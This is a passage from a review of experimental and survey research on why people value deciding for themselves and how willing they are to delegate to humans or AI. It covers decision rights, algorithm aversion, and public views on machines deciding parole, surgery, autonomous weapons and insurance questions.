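Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, distinguish three things a person might want from control. Independence is not being affected by another person's decision. Power is affecting another person's earnings or deciding on their behalf. Self-reliance is carrying out one's own decision, whether or not anyone else is involved. They repeated the Zurich experiment with students in France and Japan, and varied who would decide if the principal delegated. In one version it was a person, as before. In another, a computer program decided and nobody else was affected, so neither independence nor power could be a motive. In the third, the program decided on behalf of a person who earned money from the result but had no say, so the principal could still want power over that person but had no need to seek independence.

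The figures below are the average intrinsic value of deciding, in points, for the 274 principals in the analysis. One hundred points were worth €2.50 in France and 300 yen in Japan.

| Who decides if the principal delegates | Motives that could apply | France | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Independence, power, self-reliance | 41 | 19 |
| A program, on behalf of a person | Power, self-reliance | 42 | 31 |
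| A program, with nobody else affected | Self-reliance | 37 | 41 |

The value of independence is the top row minus the middle row, which is −1 in France and −12 in Japan. The value of power is the middle row minus the bottom row, which is 6 in France and −9 in Japan. None of these four differences is statistically significant at the 5% level. The bottom row is the value of self-reliance alone, which is large and statistically significant in both countries. The students mostly wanted to carry out their own decision, and they wanted this about as much when there was no other person to resist or command.

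The students in France valued keeping the decision from a program about as much as keeping it from a person, which is consistent with wanting to decide for themselves. The Japanese students valued keeping it from a program about twice as much, which could mean that some of them disliked having a program decide. This is weak evidence about machines in general, because the program always picked the version of the project that favored the other side and chose its effort at random. Principals could refuse it by setting a high minimum, but they had no reason to think it was good at the job. Ferreira and colleagues ran further treatments to test whether people were just avoiding chance, and found no significant evidence that they were.

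Other experiments disagree about whether it matters that the other decider is human. Ferreira and colleagues report that Neri and Rommeswinkel, using a different design, found that people were motivated by independence and, again, not by power. Freundt and colleagues had people pay to choose between two options that they found equally good. When a coin toss replaced the human delegate, the average payment fell by half, though 46.7% of participants still paid something to choose. Half of the value of choosing therefore seems to depend on keeping the choice from another person. The other half may reflect a wish to decide or a dislike of leaving things to chance.

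### The people who would rather not choose

Participants disagreed in ways that the averages don't show. The main experiments by Freundt and colleagues involved 1,422 people online. In the first part, each person made ten choices between two lotteries. One always offered a 75% chance of 1,600 points and a 25% chance of 600. The other offered an even chance of 600 points or a larger prize, which a computer adjusted to find the amount at which the person liked both lotteries equally. In the second part, the person decided, at a series of prices, whether to choose between those two lotteries themselves or let another participant choose. Some of the prices were negative, so the person received a bonus for choosing. The other participant earned a fixed fee regardless of the result.

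Of the participants, 53.8% would pay to choose, 19.1% would pay nothing either way, and the rest would pay to have the other participant choose. Those who wanted to choose would pay an average of 14% of the lottery's expected value, and those who wanted to avoid choosing would pay 9%. Because these payments partly cancel out, the average payment for choosing across all participants was 5%. In a smaller laboratory version with Swiss students and higher stakes, 45.5% would pay to choose and 22.8% would pay not to.

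The method relies on each person valuing the two lotteries equally. The choices support this, since the 743 people who ended up choosing split almost evenly, with 49.3% taking one lottery and 50.7% the other. The researchers excluded 370 people because they could not find the point at which those people valued the lotteries equally, so the shares describe people with reasonably clear preferences about the lotteries.

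It is less clear why a quarter of people would pay to avoid a choice. Some may like leaving a choice between equals to chance, and may see giving it to the other participant as a way to do that. Freundt and colleagues say their data cannot separate this from a dislike of choosing. Another possible reason is to avoid responsibility, though this hardly applies to two equally good lotteries. Bartling and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which some people handed over a decision between a fair and an unfair division of money, even though they gained nothing by it. If the same motive applies to harder decisions, people could want to hand over the ones with the greatest moral burden.

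The payments were also unrelated to online participants' scores on standard autonomy questionnaires, including one on the desire for control.

### How far the results reach

The sums in these experiments are small. The Zurich participants earned about 75 francs for a session of two to three hours, and the online participants in the lottery experiment earned about £2 from their choices. The value of deciding doubled when the Zurich payoffs doubled, but that comparison involved only a few francs.

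Nearly all of these results also come from students or young volunteers at universities in rich countries. The main exception is the online lottery experiment, whose participants came from many countries, although most were European. They showed the same mix of people who want to choose and people who do not.

The decisions were private and had little meaning. Participants picked a shape, a lottery, a project or a quiz question to bet on, and their choices affected their own earnings and at most those of one stranger. People might pay more to keep decisions that express who they are, such as where to live or whom to marry. They might pay less outside the laboratory, where delegating frees up time, whereas people who delegated in the shapes task could only watch a screen while the algorithm chose.

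These results do not apply to decisions that someone else would make anyway, such as hiring or bail. Even for private decisions, none of these experiments offered the same people both a competent human and an equally competent machine. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf did, using an AI agent as the machine.

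## Delegating to an AI agent compared with a human agent

Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf ran two laboratory experiments in which participants' decisions affected their pay. One involved hiring, which requires judging people, and the other involved forecasting, which is more analytical. The experiments also differed in the kind and number of decisions. Each participant answered separately about an AI agent and a human agent, so a gap between the two answers can't come from having asked different groups.

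Participants could have earned more by delegating more to both agents, but they held back even when they knew that the agents performed better. Participants were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf infer that algorithm aversion may come less from distrust of AI than from a general preference for making decisions oneself. To increase the use of algorithms, they advise addressing people's worries about control as well as building trust.

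Participants were more reluctant to delegate to a human agent than to an AI agent, which matches what Dietvorst and colleagues found with forecasts. If the study had offered only the AI agent, their reluctance would have looked like algorithm aversion.

### Why people might refuse both agents

Several motives could lie behind the two refusals. Suppose that a person keeps a decision whenever

own accuracy + value of deciding > agent's accuracy − dislike of the agent

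where both accuracies are what the person believes them to be, and the other two terms are in the same units, the percentage points of accuracy that the person would give up. Dislike of machines enters only for the AI agent. The value of deciding applies to both agents, but so does the person's belief about their own accuracy.

In an invented example, a participant is right 65% of the time, and both agents are right 80% of the time. She has read the agents' figures but doesn't fully believe them. She expects the AI to be right 74% of the time, the human 70%, and herself 72%. If she places no value on deciding for herself, she will delegate to the AI but not to the human. If she values it at 3 percentage points of accuracy, she will refuse both, because deciding for herself is then worth 75 points to her. A researcher who assumed that she believed the true figures would conclude that she was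 willing to give up 15 points of accuracy to decide for herself, when she would give up only 3.

Overconfidence is therefore a serious alternative explanation, even when people know how well an agent performs. They can accept that an agent beats the average participant and still think it would not beat them. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, in *Collaboration and delegation between humans and artificial intelligence*, attribute poor delegation to a better AI to people's misjudgment of their own ability. Asking participants to estimate their own accuracy and each agent's, as Owens and colleagues did with human partners, would show how much reluctance remains after accounting for these beliefs.

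Disbelief in the stated performance is a less complete explanation of the pattern that Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf found. People would have to doubt both agents' performance, and doubt the human's more. That is possible, since they may expect a machine with a good record to keep performing well and a person with the same record to have bad days. But the preference for the AI would then be a judgment about results, which would leave little room for the idea that people resist AI because they distrust machines in particular.

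Some participants could also dislike machines without it showing in the averages. If a quarter of participants would delegate only to a person and half only to an AI, the group as a whole would favor the AI. The experiments are good evidence that dislike of machines is not the main reason people are reluctant to delegate, but they don't rule out that some people feel it.

### Putting a price on ceding control

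In an earlier paper, *Measuring Preferences for Algorithms*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2024) studied reluctance toward an algorithm alone. They propose measuring it with a series of choices between relying on one's own assessment and ceding control to the algorithm, with the money at stake for ceding control changing from one choice to the next. The point at which a participant switches shows how averse they are to the algorithm, or how keen on it.

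In an invented example, a participant is right 60% of the time and earns €10 for each correct answer, so her answers are worth €6 on average. The algorithm is right 80% of the time. If the menu offers €7.50 for each correct answer by the algorithm, delegating is also worth €6 on average, so someone who cared only about money would switch at that point. If she refuses at €9 and accepts at €10, she turns down an average of €7.20 but accepts €8, so she requires between €1.20 and €2 extra per decision, on average, to delegate. Someone who accepts at €6 is giving up money to use the algorithm.

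Only some participants in the experiment received information about the algorithm's performance. The information made them more willing to rely on the algorithm when ceding control cost more than trusting their own assessment. In those cases the payment favors the participant's own answer, so greater accuracy is the main reason to use the algorithm. Some of the reluctance therefore came from doubt about the algorithm's results, as the performance explanation predicts. Yet even informed participants used the algorithm less than would have maximized their earnings.

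In such a menu, the wish to decide could explain at most this remaining underuse, since overconfidence and dislike of machines may also contribute to it.

### Varying the agent, the profit and the final say

Another way to separate the motives is to vary the features of human and machine independently. Schaap and Bosse (2025), in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, asked 211 British adults to imagine investing 10% of their monthly income in the stock market. Participants read descriptions of a human expert and an algorithm side by side. Each offered an estimated profit of either 3% or 21%, and each either left the participant the final say or automatically invested the money from the participant's bank account. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the 16 possible pairings.

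Participants then marked their choice on a scale from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). The average was 3.75, slightly closer to the expert than the midpoint of 4, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.127). Profit and who had the final say both affected the choice.

| What one side offered | Average choice with it | Average choice without it | Difference |
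|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm: 21% profit instead of 3% | 4.97 | 2.57 | +2.40 |
| Expert: 21% profit instead of 3% | 2.67 | 4.80 | −2.13 |
| Algorithm: participant has the final say | 3.99 | 3.49 | +0.50 |
| Expert: participant has the final say | 3.43 | 4.10 | −0.67 |

The average choice was 6.20, close to the top of the scale, when only the algorithm offered the high profit, and 1.78, close to the bottom, when only the expert did. When both offered the same profit, participants leaned slightly toward the expert (3.38 if both offered 3%, and 3.64 if both offered 21%). People may therefore mildly prefer humans when the two options are otherwise equal, but a large advantage for the machine outweighs that preference.

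The final say mattered much less than profit, partly because the two profit levels, 3% and 21%, were so far apart. Few real choices between a human and a machine involve a return seven times as high. If each percentage point of profit counted equally, the differences in the table would make the final say over an algorithm worth about 4 points of return, and the final say over an expert about 6. These conversions are rough because nobody saw a profit between the two levels, and the sample is too small to give much weight to the gap between 4 and 6. They suggest that the final say would have mattered much more relative to profit if the algorithm had beaten the expert by only a few points.

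People also wanted a say over the expert at least as much as over the algorithm. This matches the laboratory result in which people were reluctant to delegate to either agent, and a fear specific to machines would not easily explain it. It is less clear that people wanted a say for its own sake. Being able to reject a recommendation let them stop bad investments and keep money from leaving their account without their approval. The experiment does not separate these practical benefits from any value people placed on the say itself.

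Schaap and Bosse also ran a version with money at stake, in which 210 people had £1 to invest and faced the same 16 pairings. Across three experiments about investment or dating, with 841 participants, they found limited evidence of a default aversion to algorithms. Both control and benefits affected choices, and their relative weight depended on the setting.

Their earlier experiments had similar results. Schaap and Bosse cite them as evidence that people accept algorithms when the predicted outcomes are better or when people keep some control over the decision. According to Antoniou, those experiments found little algorithm aversion in finance or dating. She also describes an experiment by Germann and Merkle, who paid participants according to their decisions. They found that participants had no strong preference between a human and an algorithm as financial intermediary and mainly looked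 at investment returns.

These findings are consistent with the reluctance to delegate that Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf found. Participants in the investment scenario had to choose one of two agents and could not invest the money themselves. Those who would have preferred to do so had no way to show it, and may well have picked whichever agent promised more. The laboratory participants could keep the decision, and often did.

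### Why a machine may be the easier one to delegate to

People also preferred the machine to another person in other experiments in which they chose for themselves. *Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* (2026) used a version of the trust game, in which one player lends money and another decides whether to repay it. Lenders were more willing to delegate the lending decision to an algorithm than to a human.

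Borrowers were less likely to repay when the lender had delegated the decision, and the drop was larger when the delegate was an algorithm, even though the monetary incentives were the same. Borrowers explained that the lender had shown little effort or involvement. Lenders therefore preferred the algorithm even though it reduced repayment more. Either they were willing to lose money to avoid a human delegate, or they misjudged how borrowers would see their choice.

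People who delegate a decision and people affected by it may thus want different things. The job seekers in Wang and colleagues' study wanted a human to make the final hiring decision, but the laboratory participants who delegated hiring decisions preferred to give them to an AI. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) also found that people making a real moral decision delegated it more often to an AI than to a person, partly because this shifted responsibility. Employers may like using a machine because nobody seems to have made the decision personally, and applicants may dislike it for the same reason.

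A wish for self-determination could also lead people to prefer delegating to a machine. Delegating to a person means accepting that person's will in place of one's own, while a machine may seem more like a tool. If participants see an AI agent as something like the coin toss that Freundt and colleagues used in place of a human delegate, their greater reluctance to delegate to a human agent would reflect a wish not to be under someone else's control. But the students whom Ferreira and colleagues studied were not reliably more reluctant to delegate a decision to a person than to a program, so it is unclear how far people treat a machine as another decision-maker.

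Some evidence does not fit a simple wish to stay in charge. In *Trust in the machine* (Ferraz, Houf and colleagues, 2024), participants repeatedly chose among options with uncertain payoffs or let an algorithm choose for them. They delegated more when the algorithm was fully automated, which should deter anyone who wants a say in each decision. They may have valued saving effort more than making one more choice in a long series.

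### What people would give AI agents in daily life

Laboratory tasks leave out most of the reasons people might want an agent, such as saving time on a chore. The survey of AI agents by Wheeler and colleagues covers these uses. Respondents, who had all used AI before, each judged nine scenarios, one from each of nine areas of life. The researchers drew each scenario at random from five in that area, so each of the 45 uses received about 58 answers. People were most willing to delegate communication and travel tasks, and less willing to delegate tasks involving mental health, physical health and work.

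Apart from trust in the agent, the answers associated with wanting more automation were having used AI for the same task before, expecting to save money, and wanting the AI to take the lead. Privacy concerns varied a good deal between areas of life, but they were not associated with wanting more automation after the researchers controlled for the other answers.

The link with trust supports the performance explanation and seems to contradict Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf's conclusion, but both can be right. Trust may explain why one person delegates more than another, or why people would let an agent book a flight but not comfort them, even if nearly everyone also keeps some decisions because they like making them. A correlation between trust and automation also doesn't establish which comes first. People who want to avoid a task have a reason to think well of the agent that would do it,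 and Hüholt and Szech found that participants rated an AI's moral abilities more highly when they could delegate to it.

When respondents explained their preferences in their own words, they often wanted the AI to do much of the work while a person stayed involved, supervised it or kept the final decision. Wheeler and colleagues therefore distinguish carrying out a task from having authority over it. They also describe an audit by Shao and colleagues of 844 tasks in 104 American occupations, in which workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI. For nearly half of the tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than experts thought technically necessary.

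An experiment that only lets people keep a decision or give it up entirely can't measure such preferences. Someone who refuses to delegate a forecast might gladly let an AI prepare it and then approve the result. Part of the reluctance that Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf measured may therefore be about losing the final say rather than handing over the work. The survey is limited too, because its respondents gave up nothing by asking for a final say. In practice, approving each step takes time, and a person who approves every booking and message loses much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

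## Moral decisions in imagined scenarios: cars, parole, surgery and weapons

People who let an AI agent book a flight may still object to a machine deciding whether a prisoner goes free or a child has an operation. Much of the evidence on such decisions comes from vignettes, short written scenarios that participants judge without real consequences. *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine vignette studies on driving, law, medicine and war. The participants lived in the United States and Canada and were recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

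Except in the driving scenario, participants judged these cases as onlookers. A doctor, an officer or a parole committee decides about somebody else, so a preference for the human can't come from participants' wish to decide for themselves. It could come from doubts about the machine's results or about who controls it, or from a dislike of machines as such.

### How people rated human and machine deciders

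In the driving study, 242 people read that driving sometimes involves decisions of life and death. Half then read that a human driver would make these decisions in a new car model, and half that an autonomous computer program would. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated whether it was appropriate for this decider to make the decisions, whether it should be the one to make them, and whether the law or someone else should forbid it (reverse-scored). The three ratings were averaged into a permissibility score, which was 4.33 for the driver and 2.80 for the program.

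The parole study had 241 participants and compared a state committee of legal experts, mental health experts and community representatives with CompNet, a supercomputer that government agencies use for calculations and decisions. In the medical scenario, a car has hit a child named Jason, who will probably be paralyzed. Surgery could repair his spinal cord but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents in time. Either Dr. Jones or a computer system called HealthComp decides to operate. In the military scenario, either Colonel Jones or CompNet orders a drone to fire at a suspected terrorist in a crowded suburb of Baghdad.

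| Scenario | Result that participants read about | Human | Machine | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | None | 4.33 | 2.80 | 1.53 |
| Parole | None | 3.42 | 1.80 | 1.62 |
| Surgery | The child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 | 0.90 |
| Drone strike | The missile misses the terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 | 1.28 |
| Drone strike | Average of a version that fails and a version that succeeds | 3.53 | 1.90 | 1.63 |
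| Surgery | The child recovers fully | 3.43 | 2.71 | 0.72 |

The figures are mean permissibility ratings. The machine scored lower every time, and in all but one row the difference was more than three-quarters of a point on a scale that spans four points. Some of the scenarios were worded in the human's favor. The parole scenario listed the convict's remorse and victims' emotional testimony among the things to weigh. In the first surgery and drone studies, participants read that the human had a great capacity for compassion and that the machine totally lacked it. When Bigman and Gray removed those phrases from the drone scenario, the gap hardly changed (2.77 for the colonel and 1.65 for CompNet), so the wording was not the main cause.

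Dr. Jones also scored below the middle of the scale when the child died. Part of the unease may have been about anyone making this choice without the parents, which the study could not detect. The ratings may also predict behavior poorly, since Hüholt and Szech found that people facing a real moral decision delegated it more often to an AI than to a person.

### Machines as deciders without a mind

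Bigman and Gray propose that people object to machines partly because a moral decision seems to require a mind that can both think and feel. In the parole study, participants rated the decider on six thinking abilities, such as planning and foresight, and on six kinds of feeling, such as pain, compassion and guilt. The committee averaged 3.88 for thinking and 3.70 for feeling. CompNet averaged 2.73 for thinking and 1.20 for feeling, which is close to the lowest possible score.

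Bigman and Gray then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the gap between human and machine would remain if participants thought both had the same amount of mind. In the parole study the gap shrank from about 1.6 points to about 0.6. In the scenarios where the child or the four schoolchildren died, the remaining gap was too small to distinguish from chance. They conclude that perceived mind partly explains the aversion.

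This kind of analysis can't establish causation. The same people rated the decider's mind and its permissibility within a few minutes, so someone who already disapproved of CompNet may have rated its mind lower for that reason. The analysis also compares people who saw equal minds in the human and the machine. There were few such people because nearly everyone rated the machine's feelings close to 1 and the human's between 3 and 4.

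A further study gives better evidence because it manipulated the decision-maker's mental abilities experimentally. Its 485 participants read about a human, Colonel Jones, making a risky decision about a drone strike, and the study varied how well he could think and how much he could feel. The average permissibility rating was 3.27 when he was good at thinking and 2.71 when he was poor at it, and 3.24 when he had strong feelings and 2.76 when he had weak ones. People therefore object to a lack of feeling in a human too. But the colonel with weak feelings still rated about a point higher than CompNet did in the earlier drone studies, which suggests that a lack of mind is only part of why people object to the machine.

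The idea fits more than one of the explanations for algorithm aversion. Some people may think that a decider without compassion will make worse decisions, for example by overlooking how much a victim has suffered. A good record should reduce this worry. Others may think that such a decider should not judge people even if it judges them correctly, and a good record would not answer that objection.

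### One good outcome and a good record

People might object to the machine only because they expect it to decide badly, so Bigman and Gray had the human and the machine make the same decision with the same result. In Study 5, half of the 485 participants read that the missile killed the terrorist and caused only minor injuries to a few civilians. This good result raised permissibility from 2.37 to 3.08, averaged over both deciders, but did not reliably change the gap between the colonel and CompNet. Since injured civilians are still a bad result, Study 6 used the surgery scenario with an ending in which Jason lives and regains control of his body. Participants still rated the machine's decision less permissible than the doctor's, at 2.71 versus 3.43.

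These results show that people do not object only because they picture the machine's decision going wrong. The paper also concludes that the aversion does not come from an assumption that machines will decide worse. That does not follow, because one good outcome is weak evidence of a decider's general record. Both deciders chose the same operation, which had a 5% chance of killing the child, so Jason's recovery was mostly good luck. Participants then rated whether the machine should make such decisions, which invites them to think about future patients as well.

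A hypothetical example shows how little one success should change a sensible person's mind. Suppose someone thinks a machine is equally likely to be a good one, which succeeds 95% of the time, or a poor one, which succeeds 60% of the time. They expect it to succeed 77.5% of the time. After one success they should expect about 81%, which is still below the 90% they expect from a doctor. They would need to see four successes in a row to rate the machine above the doctor, and a single failure after that would lower their estimate to about 75%.

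People may discount a machine's successes even more than this. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, gave 1,008 people in Britain advice about moral dilemmas from either a human or an AI adviser. Even people who agreed with the AI's advice expected to agree with it less often in future than with a human who had given the same advice. They seem to have regarded good advice from the AI as more of a fluke. Someone who thinks this way can approve of a machine's decision in a successful operation and still not want it to make the next one.

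### Advice, feeling and a known success rate

Bigman and Gray also tried three ways of making the machine more acceptable, all with the surgery scenario. The first was to limit it to advice. Of 100 people, 4 wanted HealthComp to decide, 32 wanted Dr. Jones to decide alone, and 64 wanted Dr. Jones to decide after hearing HealthComp's recommendation. Participants did not know how accurate either one was, so it is unclear whether they wanted the doctor to catch the machine's mistakes or thought the decision belonged to a human.

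The second way was to make the machine seem to have feelings. Some of the 240 participants heard a recording in which HealthComp talked about its emotions in an expressive voice, and others heard it say in a flat voice that it had none. The expressive voice raised ratings of its feelings from 1.14 to 1.95, but its permissibility rating rose only from 2.29 to 2.43, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Bigman and Gray suspect that an emotional machine is also unnerving, which would have canceled any benefit. The test was weak anyway, because 1.95 is still far below the rating participants gave humans. Bigman and Gray treat this study and the one on advice as inconclusive.

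The third way was to give the machine a better record, which directly tests the performance explanation. In one version, 201 people chose between Dr. Jones and HealthComp. When both had a success rate of 75%, 7% chose the machine. When the machine's rate was 95% and the doctor's was 75%, 72% chose the machine. The other 28% preferred the doctor, which meant accepting 20 more failures per 100 patients if they believed the figures.

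In the other version, 482 people each read about only one decision-maker, with a success rate of either 75% or 95%, and were told that doctors averaged 75%. The higher rate made no reliable difference. The 95% machine scored 2.63 and the 75% doctor 2.94, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Bigman and Gray infer that people will accept an expert machine only when a direct comparison makes its advantage obvious, and that the aversion is persistent.

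A higher success rate did not help the doctor either, since an excellent Dr. Jones scored about the same as an average one. Patients surely care how good their doctor is, so the permissibility questions probably measured who has the standing to make the decision, and people may consider any qualified doctor to have it. If so, the choices are better evidence of whether people would accept a better machine than the ratings in all the earlier studies are.

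### How error rates change opinion about autonomous weapons

Weapons that choose their own targets are a hard case for the performance explanation, because many critics say that no amount of accuracy would make them acceptable. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, tested three of the usual objections with 999 American adults. Participants read that a United Nations task force fighting Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria had learned of a suspected training camp in a village. They said whether they would prefer the commander to send a drone whose human pilot would choose the target or an autonomous drone that would choose it without further human input. People who answered "neither" then had to pick one, so choosing the autonomous drone does not necessarily mean approving of it.

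One group received no information about errors. Three others read that, according to data from past operations, the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents was the same for both drones, somewhat higher for the piloted one, or much higher for the piloted one, respectively. The researchers give the share who chose the autonomous drone only for the first group. They report the other differences as odds ratios, which are converted to approximate shares below, alongside the surgery choices from Bigman and Gray.

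| What participants knew | Chose the autonomous drone | Chose the machine for the surgery decision |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about either record | 7% | Not tested as a choice of two |
| Both equally good | About 13% | 7% |
| Machine somewhat better | About 61% | Not tested |
| Machine much better | About 66% | 72% |

The two experiments covered different topics and used different samples, but their results were similar. When the human and the machine performed equally well, almost everyone chose the human. Doubts about the machine's performance cannot explain this unless people disbelieved the figures. When the machine performed better, most people chose it. So most people value having a human decide, but less than they value a modest reduction in the risk of killing civilians.

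The remaining third are harder to interpret. Raising the piloted drone's risk from somewhat higher to much higher made no reliable difference (p = 0.31), so a bigger advantage for the machine probably would not have persuaded most of them. They may have believed that a machine should never decide to kill, or they may not have believed the numbers.

Disbelief is plausible, because people start with a low opinion of the autonomous drone. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka asked a separate sample of 300 Americans to estimate the risk of hitting the wrong target, and the average was about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. The riskier people thought the autonomous drone was compared with the piloted one, the less likely they were to choose it. In the main experiment, most people in the first group who chose the pilot gave reasons of this kind, such as a person's better ability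 to tell civilians from fighters. But in the separate sample, even people who thought the risks were about equal tended to prefer the pilot.

### Responsibility and dignity

Critics of these weapons also argue that nobody could be held accountable for an unlawful killing. To test whether this concern affects opinion, the researchers told a fifth group that the risks were equal and that military officers had a duty to minimize them and would be held accountable for any unlawful civilian deaths. This did not reliably increase support (p = 0.48), and a larger follow-up found the same result. In a survey of 1,037 people, 57% said it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by an autonomous drone, yet these people were no less likely to choose it. Only 8 of the 216 people given no information about risk mentioned responsibility when explaining their choice.

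Doubt about control therefore explains little of the opposition in this scenario, though it may matter more elsewhere. A sentence saying that officers are accountable is a weak safeguard, and people may assume that an army holds its commanders responsible in any case. The job seekers in Wang and colleagues' study valued a right to human review, but they could have used that right themselves, whereas a participant reading about Nigeria gains nothing from an officer's court-martial.

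The third objection is that death by algorithm violates human dignity, because a machine can't understand what it means to take a life. If people object for this reason, better targeting should not change their minds. A month after the experiment, 836 of the participants answered three questions about dignity, including whether only humans should be allowed to kill other humans. People with greater concern for dignity were less likely to choose the autonomous drone. This is partly because the questions overlap, since anyone who thinks that only humans should kill humans is likely to reject an autonomous drone. The link was not reliable in the two groups where the autonomous drone made fewer mistakes, which suggests that many people who cared about dignity were willing to set that concern aside to spare civilians.

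The word "dignity" may not capture what troubles people. In the survey of 1,037 people, 71% saw no difference in dignity between being killed by a human-controlled drone and by a computer-controlled one, but 41% thought that killing by a computer program was less ethical. Some participants wrote that any killing should be done by people, or that computers have no compassion. These comments are closer to Bigman and Gray's finding about feeling than to the legal argument about dignity.

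Other studies found that performance changes opinion about these weapons. *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems* cites a 2016 study in which Michael Horowitz found that opposition among Americans fell from 48% to 27% when the weapons protected US soldiers and worked better than remote-controlled ones. *Mind over Metal* (Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, 2026) studied opinion in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to the Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about the risk of hitting the wrong target had a similar effect in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference, and support was highest in China.

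None of these experiments measured how much better the machine would have to be for each person to support it. *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence* (Chan and Kurtis, 2026), an experiment registered in May 2026, is designed to find the smallest improvement at which each participant would support autonomous weapons or AI judges. This would distinguish people who would refuse the machine however much better it was from those who only want a larger margin. The experiment also includes a donation task with money at stake.

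### The belief that machines only weigh consequences

An error rate is persuasive when everyone agrees on what counts as an error. Killing a civilian by mistake counts, but many moral decisions have no agreed measure of error. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022), in *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs*, argue that people object to how they think machines decide. People expect a machine to maximize, meaning it picks whichever option scores best on a goal set in advance and ignores everything else, such as promises, rights or the circumstances of the case.

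In the first study, 707 people each considered one of seven decisions a health insurer makes, from choosing who receives advertisements to choosing which prescriptions to cover. For every decision, participants thought an algorithm was more likely than an employee to maximize, by an average of 0.83 on a 5-point scale. In the second study, 706 people imagined that their insurer was about to give one of these decisions to an algorithm, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to change insurers. The average was 1.81 for advertisements and 3.38 for prescriptions. Across the seven decisions, people were more inclined to leave when they thought the decision was more morally significant and when they found maximizing less acceptable.

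This answers a question that Bigman and Gray left open. All of their scenarios were moral, so they could not show whether people dislike machines more in moral matters than in others. Dietvorst and Bartels tested this again with two more groups, of about 200 and 400 people. Participants considered six choices between groups of people, such as whom to rescue first from a flood and who should get store coupons. They read that a person and an algorithm would perform equally well, and marked their preference from 1 (only the person) to 7 (only the algorithm). For the decision they considered most moral, the average was 3.09 in one group and 3.18 in the other. For the least moral, it was 4.41 and 4.51, slightly on the algorithm's side. In moral matters, people leaned toward the human even though the human was no better than the machine, as they did in the surgery and drone experiments. These studies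 did not test whether a better algorithm would have changed that.

The last study, with 1,605 people, tried to separate the effect of using a machine from the effect of how the decision is made. The insurer gave the prescription decision to either a new employee or an algorithm. Some participants also read that the company would train the employee or algorithm to maximize measurable outcomes by weighing only costs and benefits.

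| Who decides which prescriptions to cover | No mention of maximizing | Trained to maximize |
|---|---|---|
| A new employee | 2.10 | 2.66 |
| An algorithm | 2.91 | 3.08 |

The figures again measure how likely people were to change insurers, so higher numbers mean stronger objections. Training made people object much more to the employee but only a little more to the algorithm, presumably because they already assumed that the algorithm would maximize. When both deciders maximized, the gap between them fell from 0.81 to 0.42, so the assumption about maximizing may account for about half of the extra objection to the algorithm. The other half remained even though the two deciders followed the same instructions. Dietvorst and Bartels suggest that people expect a human to keep considering moral rules regardless of training.

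The word "maximize" may also have made participants suspect self-interest. When an insurer weighs costs and benefits, customers may suspect that it is considering only its own costs and profits. Participants might have objected less to a hospital that maximized the number of patients who recovered. The study can't show whether participants objected to judging decisions by their results or to whose costs and benefits were counted.

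This complicates the performance explanation. If an insurer's algorithm covers a drug only when the expected benefit exceeds the cost, better predictions will help it apply that rule more accurately. That won't persuade someone who thinks the insurer should keep covering a drug that a patient already depends on, because in their view the algorithm is getting better at the wrong task. They would also object to an employee who followed the same rule, so they don't dislike machines as such. They might accept a machine that took such obligations into account, although Dietvorst and Bartels doubt that anyone could write down all the moral rules that people care about.

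### How people rate moral advice from AI

Earlier studies described an imaginary computer, but newer ones have people read what AI systems actually write about moral problems. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), by Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, compared advice from GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model in 2024, with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated the advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated the AI's answers as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate, while ratings for nuance did not differ significantly. One of the researchers, Kurt Gray, had found in 2018 that people did not want machines making moral decisions.

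An earlier study by Eyal Aharoni and colleagues had a similar result. According to The Psychologist, 286 people read ten pairs of passages about moral transgressions, one by a person and one by an AI, and tended to rate the AI's as more virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy. University students wrote the human passages, and a published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the AI's advantage to its writing style. Style is a less convincing explanation for a win over a professional columnist, though it may have helped there too. In Scientific American, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus urged caution about such tests because the problems that readers send to the column are so difficult. There are no agreed answers to check against, so the ratings measure which advice people like rather than whether it is right.

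Myers and Everett found the opposite preference, because they kept the advice the same and changed only who gave it. In their first study, participants read dilemmas such as whether to smother a crying baby to keep enemy soldiers from finding a group of people in hiding. A human or AI adviser then recommended either sacrificing one person for the greater good (the utilitarian answer) or refusing to kill. People trusted the AI adviser less than the human one, were less willing to rely on it for other issues, and said they would blame someone more for following its advice.

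Myers and Everett found that participants trusted both human and AI advisers less when they gave the utilitarian answer, even after accounting for whether participants agreed with it. In all four of their studies, with 2,604 people in total, participants also expected an AI to give utilitarian advice. This supports Dietvorst and Bartels's argument that people think machines weigh only consequences and dislike that in anyone. But the AI adviser also lost trust when it advised against killing, so this expectation does not fully explain the distrust.

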